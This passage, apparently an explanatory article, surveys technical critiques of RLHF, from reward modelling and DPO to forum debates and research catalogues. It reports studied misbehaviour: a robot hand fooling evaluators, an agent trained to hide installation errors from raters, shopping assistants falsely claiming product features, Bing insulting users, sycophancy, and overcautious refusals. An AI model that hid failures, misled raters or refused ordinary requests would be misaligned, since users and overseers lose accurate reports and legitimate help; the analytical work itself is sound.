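# Technical critiques of RLHF: the failure modes one rigorous account would have to cover

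## How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and adjusts to receive more, and a programmer has to write the rule that produces the reward. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write such a rule but people can recognise a good result. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. The system is now usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

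The method is older than those chatbots. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The usual citation is a later one: Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. An evaluator watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and go again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, supplies a useful comparison: the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand, and it produced a clumsier backflip. (The evaluators were the researchers themselves,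 so the backflip shows how little feedback the method can need and not how well it copes with hired raters. Contractors did supply the feedback for most of the paper's standard robotics tasks.)

A helpful answer is hard to define by formula. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often on tasks where the answer should have come from the supplied text (21% against 41%). Some of this gain came from first training the model to imitate written examples, and reinforcement learning added more. Critics have since found fault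 with every stage of the method.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model until it predicts well across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues text, even where a user would want a reply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), gives the example of a base model that responds to a quiz question with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training data tend to come one after another.

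One prompt can illustrate all the stages of RLHF. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert uses a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A base model might continue this prompt with a second writing exercise or a teacher's remarks on the first.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them by predicting each token, as in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, the model replies to the goldfish request with a poem, but the poem only sometimes keeps to the letter g, and SFT offers no direct way to tell the model which of its own attempts was better.

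### Comparing answers

The developers draw several responses from the fine-tuned model and ask people to choose between them. Lambert gives the example of two poems about goldfish. Poem A begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and keeps to the letter g throughout. Poem B begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and doesn't follow that rule. If a labeller picks A, the record of the comparison contains the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected one.

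RLHF uses comparisons mostly for practical reasons. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores, and telling a good poem from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Labellers may be able to say how much better a response is ("much better", "slightly better"), but developers commonly reduce the answer to a simple choice before training on it. The chosen response may still be poor, because the labeller only judged it better than the alternative.

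For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the dataset's 33,000 prompts produced a far larger number of comparisons. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most of the responses came from the SFT model, and some came from later versions. Lambert considers this important because models write differently, and comparisons help most when the text comes from the model being trained or a closely related one.

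### Fitting the reward model

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a score. To train it on choices they need an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

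$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,A)}{\exp r(x,A) + \exp r(x,B)} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training then minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$ over all the comparisons. If the reward model first scores the two goldfish poems equally, this loss pushes A's score up and B's down. The push weakens as the gap grows, and if some labellers preferred B, the gap settles where the predicted share of labellers preferring A matches the actual share. Because the reward model is a neural network, the adjustment also changes the scores of poems that nobody has compared.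 The reward model is there to provide such scores, since the next stage requires one for every response the language model tries.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues could set theirs so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average. When they trained reward models on some labellers' preferences and tested them on the rest, the models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. These accuracies are less poor than they may seem, because the labellers often disagreed with each other.

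### Optimising the policy

In the last stage, the language model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The model receives a prompt and writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO for InstructGPT) makes high-scoring responses more likely. This stage needs no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for it.

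Reward alone would be a dangerous target, since the reward model has seen only certain kinds of text and its scores may mean little elsewhere. The objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

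The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses $y$ that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

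This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and build on:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy is a reweighted copy of the reference model. Each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. The results are then divided by their total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

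The goldfish poems show how much depends on $\beta$. Pretend that A and B are the only possible responses, that the SFT model writes A 25% of the time and B 75%, and that the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. (These numbers are invented.)

| $\beta$ | Factor by which A gains on B | Share of A in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 71% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

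The reward model has the same opinion in each of the last three rows: A beats B with a probability of 73%.

Training is necessary even though the solution is known, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could give, which nobody can compute for real text. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by sampling, and a finite training run may stop well short of it. Developers also add their own terms to the objective. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in further pretraining because RLHF had made the model worse at several standard language tests. The process usually continues beyond one pass. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, production teams keep updating the comparisons, the prompts and the reward model.

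### Best-of-N, DPO, RLAIF and RLVR

Several relatives of RLHF keep most of this pipeline and change one part of it.

Best-of-N changes the optimisation step by leaving the language model's weights alone. The developer draws N responses to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish and N is 16, the model has to write sixteen poems, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

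Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning with it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the comparisons and the two language models:

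$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right).$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes poem A more likely relative to poem B than it was under the reference model. DPO has the same target as RLHF and also makes the Bradley-Terry assumption. In practice, standard DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores new responses throughout training.

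In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, instead of a person, compares the two poems and picks one, usually guided by written principles. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course notes, gives Anthropic's Constitutional AI as an example, in which people write the principles once and don't have to label each response. Using a model this way is cheap, but the model passes on whatever biases it has.

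*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the learned reward model with a programmatic check, such as matching the answer to a mathematics problem or running code. A program could check that every sentence in a poem about a goldfish starts with g, but not whether the poem is any good. Preferences become useful roughly where such checks are no longer possible.

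### What laboratories do now

Few current assistants are trained with RLHF alone. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of post-training methods, found that application papers from 2023 to 2025 shifted clearly towards combining the two. The best-documented training recipes come from developers who publish their models' weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares several of these recipes, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the one used for Olmo 3, a model family with open weights and training data.

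| Model | Stages after pretraining, in order | Account |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT; reward model; reinforcement learning against it | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT on about 1 million examples; preference training on about 1 million pairs; RLVR on about 10,000 prompts | Lambert |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | SFT on over 100,000 reasoning samples; large-scale RLVR; SFT on about 800,000 samples, most of them the model's own filtered reasoning; reinforcement learning with both verifiable rewards and preference reward models | Lambert |
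| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models; DPO on about 200,000 pairs; RLVR on about 105,000 prompts, with no KL penalty | Karouzos and colleagues |

Preference training used to be the central part of the training process and is now one of several parts. In DeepSeek R1 it comes at the end, for final refinement. The KL penalty is no longer standard either. In 2026 multi-teacher on-policy distillation also became popular. Developers train several specialist models, then teach a single final model to match them on text that the final model writes itself. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, though he adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about using the technique.

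Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model is still used. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes such a stage and calls it RLHF. But its developers used an existing reward model and collected no new human labels, so no person compared the model's own answers in that stage. "Human feedback" in a current recipe can therefore mean human judgements that reach the model indirectly, through one or two intermediate steps.

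Lambert reports that the leading models, including ChatGPT and Claude, go through many rounds of training whose full details their developers have not released, and that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI comparisons in the newest ones. This makes it hard to attribute a chatbot's behaviour to RLHF, because the behaviour might equally come from the SFT examples, an AI judge or a verifiable reward. The Olmo 3 developers released a copy of the model from each stage, so researchers can measure a behaviour before and after every step, whereas with a closed model they can examine only the final version.

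## The existing critiques and the standard a single account must meet

Critics of RLHF face the same problem of attribution, and they do not all use the name for the same method. Their criticism is also scattered. Some is in comment threads on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the risks of AI, and some is in a list of twenty problems that one researcher posted there. The academic literature adds a large technical survey and a critique concerned mainly with ethics and system safety.

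### The dispute over outer alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Forum writers often divide it into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective that would produce results people like if a system maximised it perfectly. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective, including in situations unlike its training. RLHF bears on outer alignment because it provides an objective where nobody could write one. Forum writers disagree about how far that goes towards a solution.

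The critics' main point is that a reward model learns to predict approval. A response that fools the rater earns as much as one that deserves its rating, so strong optimisation will favour fooling the rater wherever that is easier. Their usual example comes from OpenAI's early experiments. The researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it seemed to the evaluators to be grasping. (One participant thought this a very weak example, because the clip shows clearly enough that the hand never holds the ball.)

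Another complaint is that RLHF specifies almost nothing. One critic compared it to a reward button with no instructions for when to press it, and noted that animal trainers have long worked the same way. The same critic thought RLHF was about as robust as an old proposal to teach machines human values from smiling faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had objected that maximising such a measure would not give people what they wanted, a failure usually caricatured as a machine tiling the universe with smiley faces.

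A defender replied that rewards learned from feedback can withstand more optimisation than earlier reward functions before they produce unintended results. The defender saw RLHF as progress but not a solution, and asked whether better versions could withstand enough optimisation to train systems that do most alignment research. When another participant offered the backflip as an alignment problem that RLHF had solved, the critic answered that by this standard every gain in capability counts as solving an alignment problem, and a bigger model would solve the "pretend to be Barack Obama" alignment problem.

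Part of the dispute was factual. The critic had described raters who think about each item for a few seconds. A researcher who worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions with citations, replied that its contractors mostly had undergraduate degrees, worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The critic withdrew the claim about a few seconds but kept the conclusion.

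Both sides accept that a learned reward fails under enough optimisation. Much of their dispute is about how much optimisation that takes, but they argued without measuring it.

### Two catalogues of faults

Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023) condenses many such posts and comments into twenty numbered points. It covers "vanilla" RLHF, the narrow method behind ChatGPT, but not broader plans that use human feedback as one component. The points fall into six groups, and Segerie gives a verdict on most of them.

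| Group | Points | Segerie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable current models | 1–3: everyday failures, including successful attacks through the prompt; mode collapse (outputs concentrated on a few responses when many would do); the need for a KL penalty | The everyday failures are the worst of these, and will probably fade |
| Incentives from reinforcement learning | 4–8: more goal-directed behaviour; self-preservation and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong); deception; hidden reasoning; faster progress in AI capabilities | Likely to matter more in future; unsure about point 4 |
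| Human feedback | 9–12: cost; rater error; reliance on a learned proxy; oversight at scale | AI feedback may help with all four |
| Superficial alignment | 13–16: bad behaviour still available beneath the surface; dangerous early training; no specification; easy reversal by further fine-tuning | Mostly low priority |
| Control of very capable systems | 17–18: directing a system at a chosen goal; keeping it open to correction | Little evidence so far |
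| Generalisation | 19–20: new and more dangerous situations; capabilities that outrun alignment | Plausible, the last more speculative |

Segerie acknowledges the weakness of this arrangement. He would prefer two or three main problems, each with its own mechanism, but writes that he is too confused to find them. He also says that the last four points are not specifically objections to RLHF.

His list is numbered by what worried him, so a reader can't tell from it how many separate things are wrong with RLHF. Mode collapse is point 2 and the KL penalty is point 3, although he describes mode collapse as what happens without the penalty. Point 4 rests on an anecdote about an over-optimised model that steered every text towards a wedding party, which could easily be the same fault. Point 1 groups a chatbot's ordinary mistakes with deliberate attacks on it. The evidence for a point is often just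 another forum post.

Segerie then co-wrote a much larger catalogue with 31 others, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). It surveys over 250 papers, sorts the problems by the part of the method in which they arise, and labels each one tractable or fundamental. A fundamental problem is one that developers could overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. Its headings list 23 problems, 13 of them tractable and 10 fundamental.

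| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, such as careless mistakes by raters | 4, such as raters' inability to judge very difficult tasks |
| Reward model | 1, the difficulty of evaluating it | 4, such as the use of one reward function for people who disagree |
| Policy | 4, such as mode collapse | 2, such as bad behaviour in deployment despite correct rewards in training |
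| Reward model and policy together | 2, such as errors that build up when each affects the other's data | None |

This arrangement is better than Segerie's because a reader who knows the pipeline knows where to look for each cause. However, the labels "tractable" and "fundamental" need some care, because they indicate whether a solution would still count as RLHF, which has little to do with how hard the solution is to find. Casper and colleagues label attackers' ability to exploit policies tractable, but concede that in practice nobody has managed to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks. They label the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental, though anyone who pays people to label data faces it. They also label it fundamental that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, but say this is really a limitation of AI alignment in general. They consider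 five of their 23 labels marginal.

Their definition of RLHF requires a reward model, so a developer who switches to DPO is no longer using RLHF but still has the same raters, comparisons and Bradley-Terry assumption. Calling a problem fundamental therefore doesn't show which alternative avoids it.

The larger gap is that the list doesn't mark which entries are well supported, although its evidence ranges from theorems about optimal agents to experiments with simulated robots and press reports about chatbots. Casper and colleagues do say that it is unclear how much RLHF causes sycophancy, and what exactly caused the political bias that researchers had found in ChatGPT models. They give mode collapse a single paragraph. They class it as tractable because developers could use forms of reinforcement learning that aim for a chosen distribution of outputs, but they don't discuss the drawbacks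 of such a change.

### The sociotechnical critique

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, take the technical problems from Casper and colleagues and add that these concern only a model's training, not its interaction with users. Their own critique is sociotechnical, meaning they consider an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They accept that RLHF and RLAIF have improved language models but deny that either method comes close to making AI safe or ethical.

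Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues focus mostly on the goals that raters are given. Researchers at Anthropic had proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because these criteria were "simple and memorable". A later Anthropic paper mostly left crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that without clear guidelines, different raters will apply different standards, and nobody will have decided what the system should do. The goals also conflict. For example, a model that has learned too much caution may refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process.

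Their sharper objection is to the training question about harm, which asks the AI judge in Constitutional AI to pick the less harmful of two responses. A harmful response can therefore win whenever the alternative is worse. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, a choice between two harmful answers can affect the reward model's training in exactly the same way as a choice between two harmless ones. To mark both harmful answers as unacceptable, a developer has to add something else, such as an absolute rating or a refusal among the options.

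Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues are less convincing on honesty. They argue that language models cannot express appropriate uncertainty because the models cannot introspect. When a model writes "I'm not sure", those words may simply be a likely continuation. Even if so, a model's confidence can still match how often it is right, a property called calibration. Casper and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration on question-answering. The model must therefore have been calibrated to some degree before RLHF, and researchers can measure calibration before and after training without settling whether models can introspect.

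They also borrow the "curse of flexibility" from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems. She argues that because software can do almost anything, its developers can lose track of what it should do and what it should never do. A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case, and a better reward model wouldn't help developers who haven't settled the chatbot's requirements. But this kind of critique doesn't estimate how often the harms occur, and because it mostly treats RLHF and RLAIF together, it is hard to separate the effects of human raters from those of any preference training.

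### The defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, the backflip paper's first author, concedes a good deal to the critics. He says that simple versions of RLHF may turn out to be totally unworkable, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a system's actions and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to correct. He wanted techniques that go beyond RLHF, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train on expensive human judgements at all, so they took little interest in what would go wrong afterwards.

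Christiano argues that the basic method had to come first because more ambitious proposals use the same machinery. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He also argues that researchers learn more about a failure from a system that exhibits it than from an argument that it will occur. Critics charge that RLHF hides problems by training models to look good. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, or train with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results. He adds that developers without RLHF would have covered up the same symptoms with cruder fixes. He thinks RLHF is probably not more dangerous than imitation at the same level of usefulness, but he is uncertain and wants experiments.

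This argument defends the decision to do the research but does not address most of RLHF's technical faults, and Christiano says elsewhere that RLHF is obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models. In a footnote he added later, which matters more for the critics' case, he says that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour in practice, compared with the training its developers would otherwise have used. He guessed in the comments that ChatGPT would have made much the same impression if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. His opponent thought that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

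Neither of them could settle this, as the later use of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence shows. In February 2023 the chatbot became notorious for manipulating and insulting its users. The opponent cited it as an example of what happens without RLHF, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had used only supervised training. Casper and colleagues cite a news article about the same chatbot when they write that RLHF can contribute to the "gaslighting" of humans. Bing was thus used as evidence both for and against RLHF, though neither side established how Microsoft had trained it.

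Christiano had a different complaint about mode collapse. Early in 2023, another forum post cited three sources to show that RLHF was not working well, and he replied that they were bad citations for that claim. One reported that fine-tuned models lose entropy, meaning that they spread probability less widely over possible outputs. Christiano said he had not seen anyone explain why this is bad. The second showed that RLHF gives models different personalities from their base models, which he did not think came close to showing harm. He pointed out that the third, Segerie's compendium, mainly links to the other two before turning to theoretical limitations.

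Christiano also distinguished two kinds of failure that critics tend to conflate. A chatbot that is unhelpful or inconsistent has usually failed to predict which response a person would rate highly, and he expects this to improve as models do. The worry about powerful systems is that they will produce exactly the response people rate highly when that response is bad, and this problem gets worse as models improve.

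A commenter in the same thread suggested a reason to care about entropy. People who know how to steer a base model may get more useful work out of it than out of the RLHF model, which would be a drawback of RLHF that most users never see. The commenter proposed testing this by giving a few complex tasks to people experienced with Loom, a tool for exploring a base model's possible continuations, and seeing which model is more useful to them. The commenter also thought that RLHF probably still makes outputs safer for the vast majority of users.

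A newer objection is that critics of RLHF have the wrong target. In a 2026 forum exchange, one writer argued that RLHF alone could not align powerful systems, partly because Claude, which the writer considered the best-behaved chatbot, had been trained with less RLHF and more AI feedback than many earlier models. This is thin evidence, since Anthropic differs from its competitors in many ways and no longer publishes such details. A commenter objected more broadly that leading laboratories no longer use RLHF in its old form by itself, so critics have to address the methods they do use. The writer agreed that the argument had been too narrow. Another participant thought it fair to criticise RLHF itself, because the essay they were discussing had named it.

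The objection is right about current practice, but it doesn't make the older criticism irrelevant, because Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek R1 all still include preference training. Whether an old fault persists in such a pipeline depends on which part of RLHF caused it.

### Seven questions for each fault

The following list is a synthesis. None of these writers proposes it, but their disagreements keep coming back to the same missing information.

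1. **Which method, and which stage of it, produced the fault?** A fault in the comparisons will probably carry over to DPO, which trains on the same kind of data. A fault that depends on errors in a learned reward model should not appear in pure RLVR, where a program does the checking. Critics have got this wrong before: they took OpenAI's text-davinci-002 as a specimen of RLHF when OpenAI had trained it by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs.

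2. **How do researchers measure it?** "Less diverse" can refer to a model's wording, its meaning or the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Two papers that use the same phrase may not disagree, or agree, about anything.

3. **What mechanism predicts it?** Casper and colleagues suggest that mode collapse comes partly from switching to a reinforcement-learning objective. If that were the whole explanation, SFT alone should leave diversity largely intact, and an experiment could show otherwise. An explanation that fits any result is no use here.

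4. **How do the base model and the SFT model behave on the same test?** Base models are sometimes sycophantic too, so a sycophantic chatbot is not by itself evidence about RLHF. Casper and colleagues drew up a list of what developers should disclose, including how they chose their raters and which loss they used for the reward model. It doesn't include copies of the model from each stage, such as the Olmo 3 developers released.

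5. **Does it grow with optimisation?** Researchers can lower $\beta$, raise the N in best-of-N or train for longer, and watch what happens. A fault that shrinks was probably a failure to learn what people wanted. One that grows while the reward keeps rising suggests that something is wrong with the reward.

6. **Whom does it harm, and in what use?** Casper and colleagues give an example that partly answers Christiano. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes. It does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth, so here a loss of variety is an improvement. If the same assistant is writing about many imaginary people, and the developer wants a balance of men and women among them, always giving the likeliest answer is a fault.

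7. **What does a fix cost?** AI raters are cheaper than people, but they also judge differently. Casper and colleagues collected three experiments in which people and AI systems disagreed in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. A fix may also give up some of the quality that RLHF was there to provide.

Political bias in ChatGPT models is a fair test of the list because Casper and colleagues report more about it than about most of their problems. The studies they cite found that the models became more biased after RLHF, which partly answers the fourth question. They also describe a possible cause in the choice of labellers. OpenAI selected labellers partly for agreement with its own researchers, and about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. But labellers at OpenAI also wrote the demonstrations for SFT, so their views could have entered the model before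 any reward model existed. Comparing the SFT and final models would help to separate these explanations, as would using a second set of labellers with different views. The survey reports neither test, nor whether the bias grows with optimisation. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether replacing the labellers would remove the bias.

### Whether one account is worth having

There is a reasonable case against collecting all these faults in one account. Segerie observes that good theories tend to be simple and unified, and his list is neither. Casper and colleagues say that only some of the challenges they list are fairly specific to RLHF, such as those of training a reward model and a policy together. Many of the others arise in machine learning generally or in any attempt at alignment. Contractor fatigue, successful jailbreaks and theorems about power-seeking agents have little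 in common except that people have mentioned them in connection with RLHF. Listing such problems together doesn't explain them, however many the list includes.

The faults of RLHF proper share the equation for the best policy, which reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. A fault can therefore come from the reference model, the reward $r$, the choice of $\beta$, or training that stops short of the best policy. The faults don't have a single cause, but because they share this equation they affect one another, and separate accounts are likely to miss that.

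Suppose that a model can answer a question in three ways. The SFT model gives a careful answer 75% of the time, an insulting one (a habit from its web text) 20% of the time and an overconfident one 5% of the time. The reward model scores the careful answer at 0 and the insulting answer at −1, as it should. It scores the overconfident answer at 1, because raters mistook confidence for knowledge. The best policies are then as follows. (The numbers are again invented.)

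| $\beta$ | Careful | Insulting | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 2% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 9% | under 0.1% | 91% |

The same change in $\beta$ that makes a model less insulting makes it more overconfident. A researcher who measured only insults would conclude, with good data, that stronger optimisation improves the model, and one who measured only overconfidence would conclude the opposite. A developer who followed either of them would make the other fault worse. Casper and colleagues cover the two sides of this trade-off in separate entries, one noting that models trained without a KL penalty often learn to write nonsense that scores well, and the other that the penalty gives the base model's biases more influence on the result.

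A technical account can leave out contractors' wages and how much RLHF has sped up the AI industry, because the equation doesn't cover these subjects and they need different evidence. The account must still cover behaviour on prompts outside training, since the purpose of training is to affect behaviour on new prompts. The equation can't predict this behaviour, because it describes the best response to each prompt and not what a neural network will do on a new one. The evidence has to come from tests outside the training conditions, and a critic has to show that RLHF does worse on them than SFT alone would have done.

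## What human comparisons fail to tell the reward model

The record of a comparison doesn't show what the rater could see, how well the rater could check it, or why one response won. If raters occasionally click the wrong button, their slips shrink the gaps between the fitted rewards but don't change the order of the responses, which becomes clear with enough comparisons. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct mistakes that most raters make in the same direction, or resolve genuine disagreements between raters.

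### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can read all of a short poem, but may see only a log of the results when judging an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns from a rater who sees only part of what happened.

In their model each run of the agent, $s$, has a true value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only an observation $o$, such as the log. The rater considers the runs that could have produced it, gives each a probability $b(s \mid o)$, and values the log at

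$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s b(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry model, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the reward. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly has learned how good each run looks to the rater.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA costs 5. The agent can also add a few characters to its command that discard any error message. Hiding a failure costs a further 1, because the user would rather know. Suppose that a rater who finds only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried CUDA. (The 20% and the further cost of 1 are invented. The other values are from the paper.)

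| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −0.2 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers installed | 1 | −0.2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table. A rater who saw everything would choose it over the logged failure only 27% of the time, but this rater, who doesn't see everything, chooses it 98% of the time. If CUDA installs successfully on half of all attempts, an agent that logs its errors averages 3.5 and one that hides them averages 3.0. Hiding them appears to average 5.4, however, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. Logging would score better only if the rater were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

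A very suspicious rater creates a different problem. When CUDA will probably fail, the agent should install only the drivers and stop, but this leaves the same log as a hidden failure. The rater therefore teaches the agent to attempt the CUDA installation anyway and leave any errors visible. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that RLHF prefers but that is worse than the truly best one must show at least one of these faults. The result extends to DPO.

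More comparisons would only measure $G_{\text{obs}}$ more precisely. A developer who knew what raters believe could try to infer the true values from their choices. In four small simulations, this method found the best policy three times and ordinary RLHF never did, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. But even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the comparisons can't show whether the user minds the agent switching them off in that case. A reward model could value doing so very highly and still fit every choice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which is also theoretical, continues this work with a simpler model of belief, in which the rater keeps track of a few features of the behaviour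 instead of its whole history. Showing raters more of what happened is the more dependable remedy.

There is some evidence of the same effect in language models. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants in simulated conversations where the assistant had a table of product features and the user could see only the price. It compared a Llama 3 model before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the user wanted, the model claimed that it had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature blank, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The probabilities the model gave when asked directly remained much more accurate than what it told the user, so it did not seem to have become more confused about the products. These figures probably overstate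 the danger in ordinary RLHF, since a shopper is easier to mislead than a paid rater with a manual.

### Raters who believe wrong answers

A rater can have all the relevant material and still approve a bad answer, because checking takes time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more common, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

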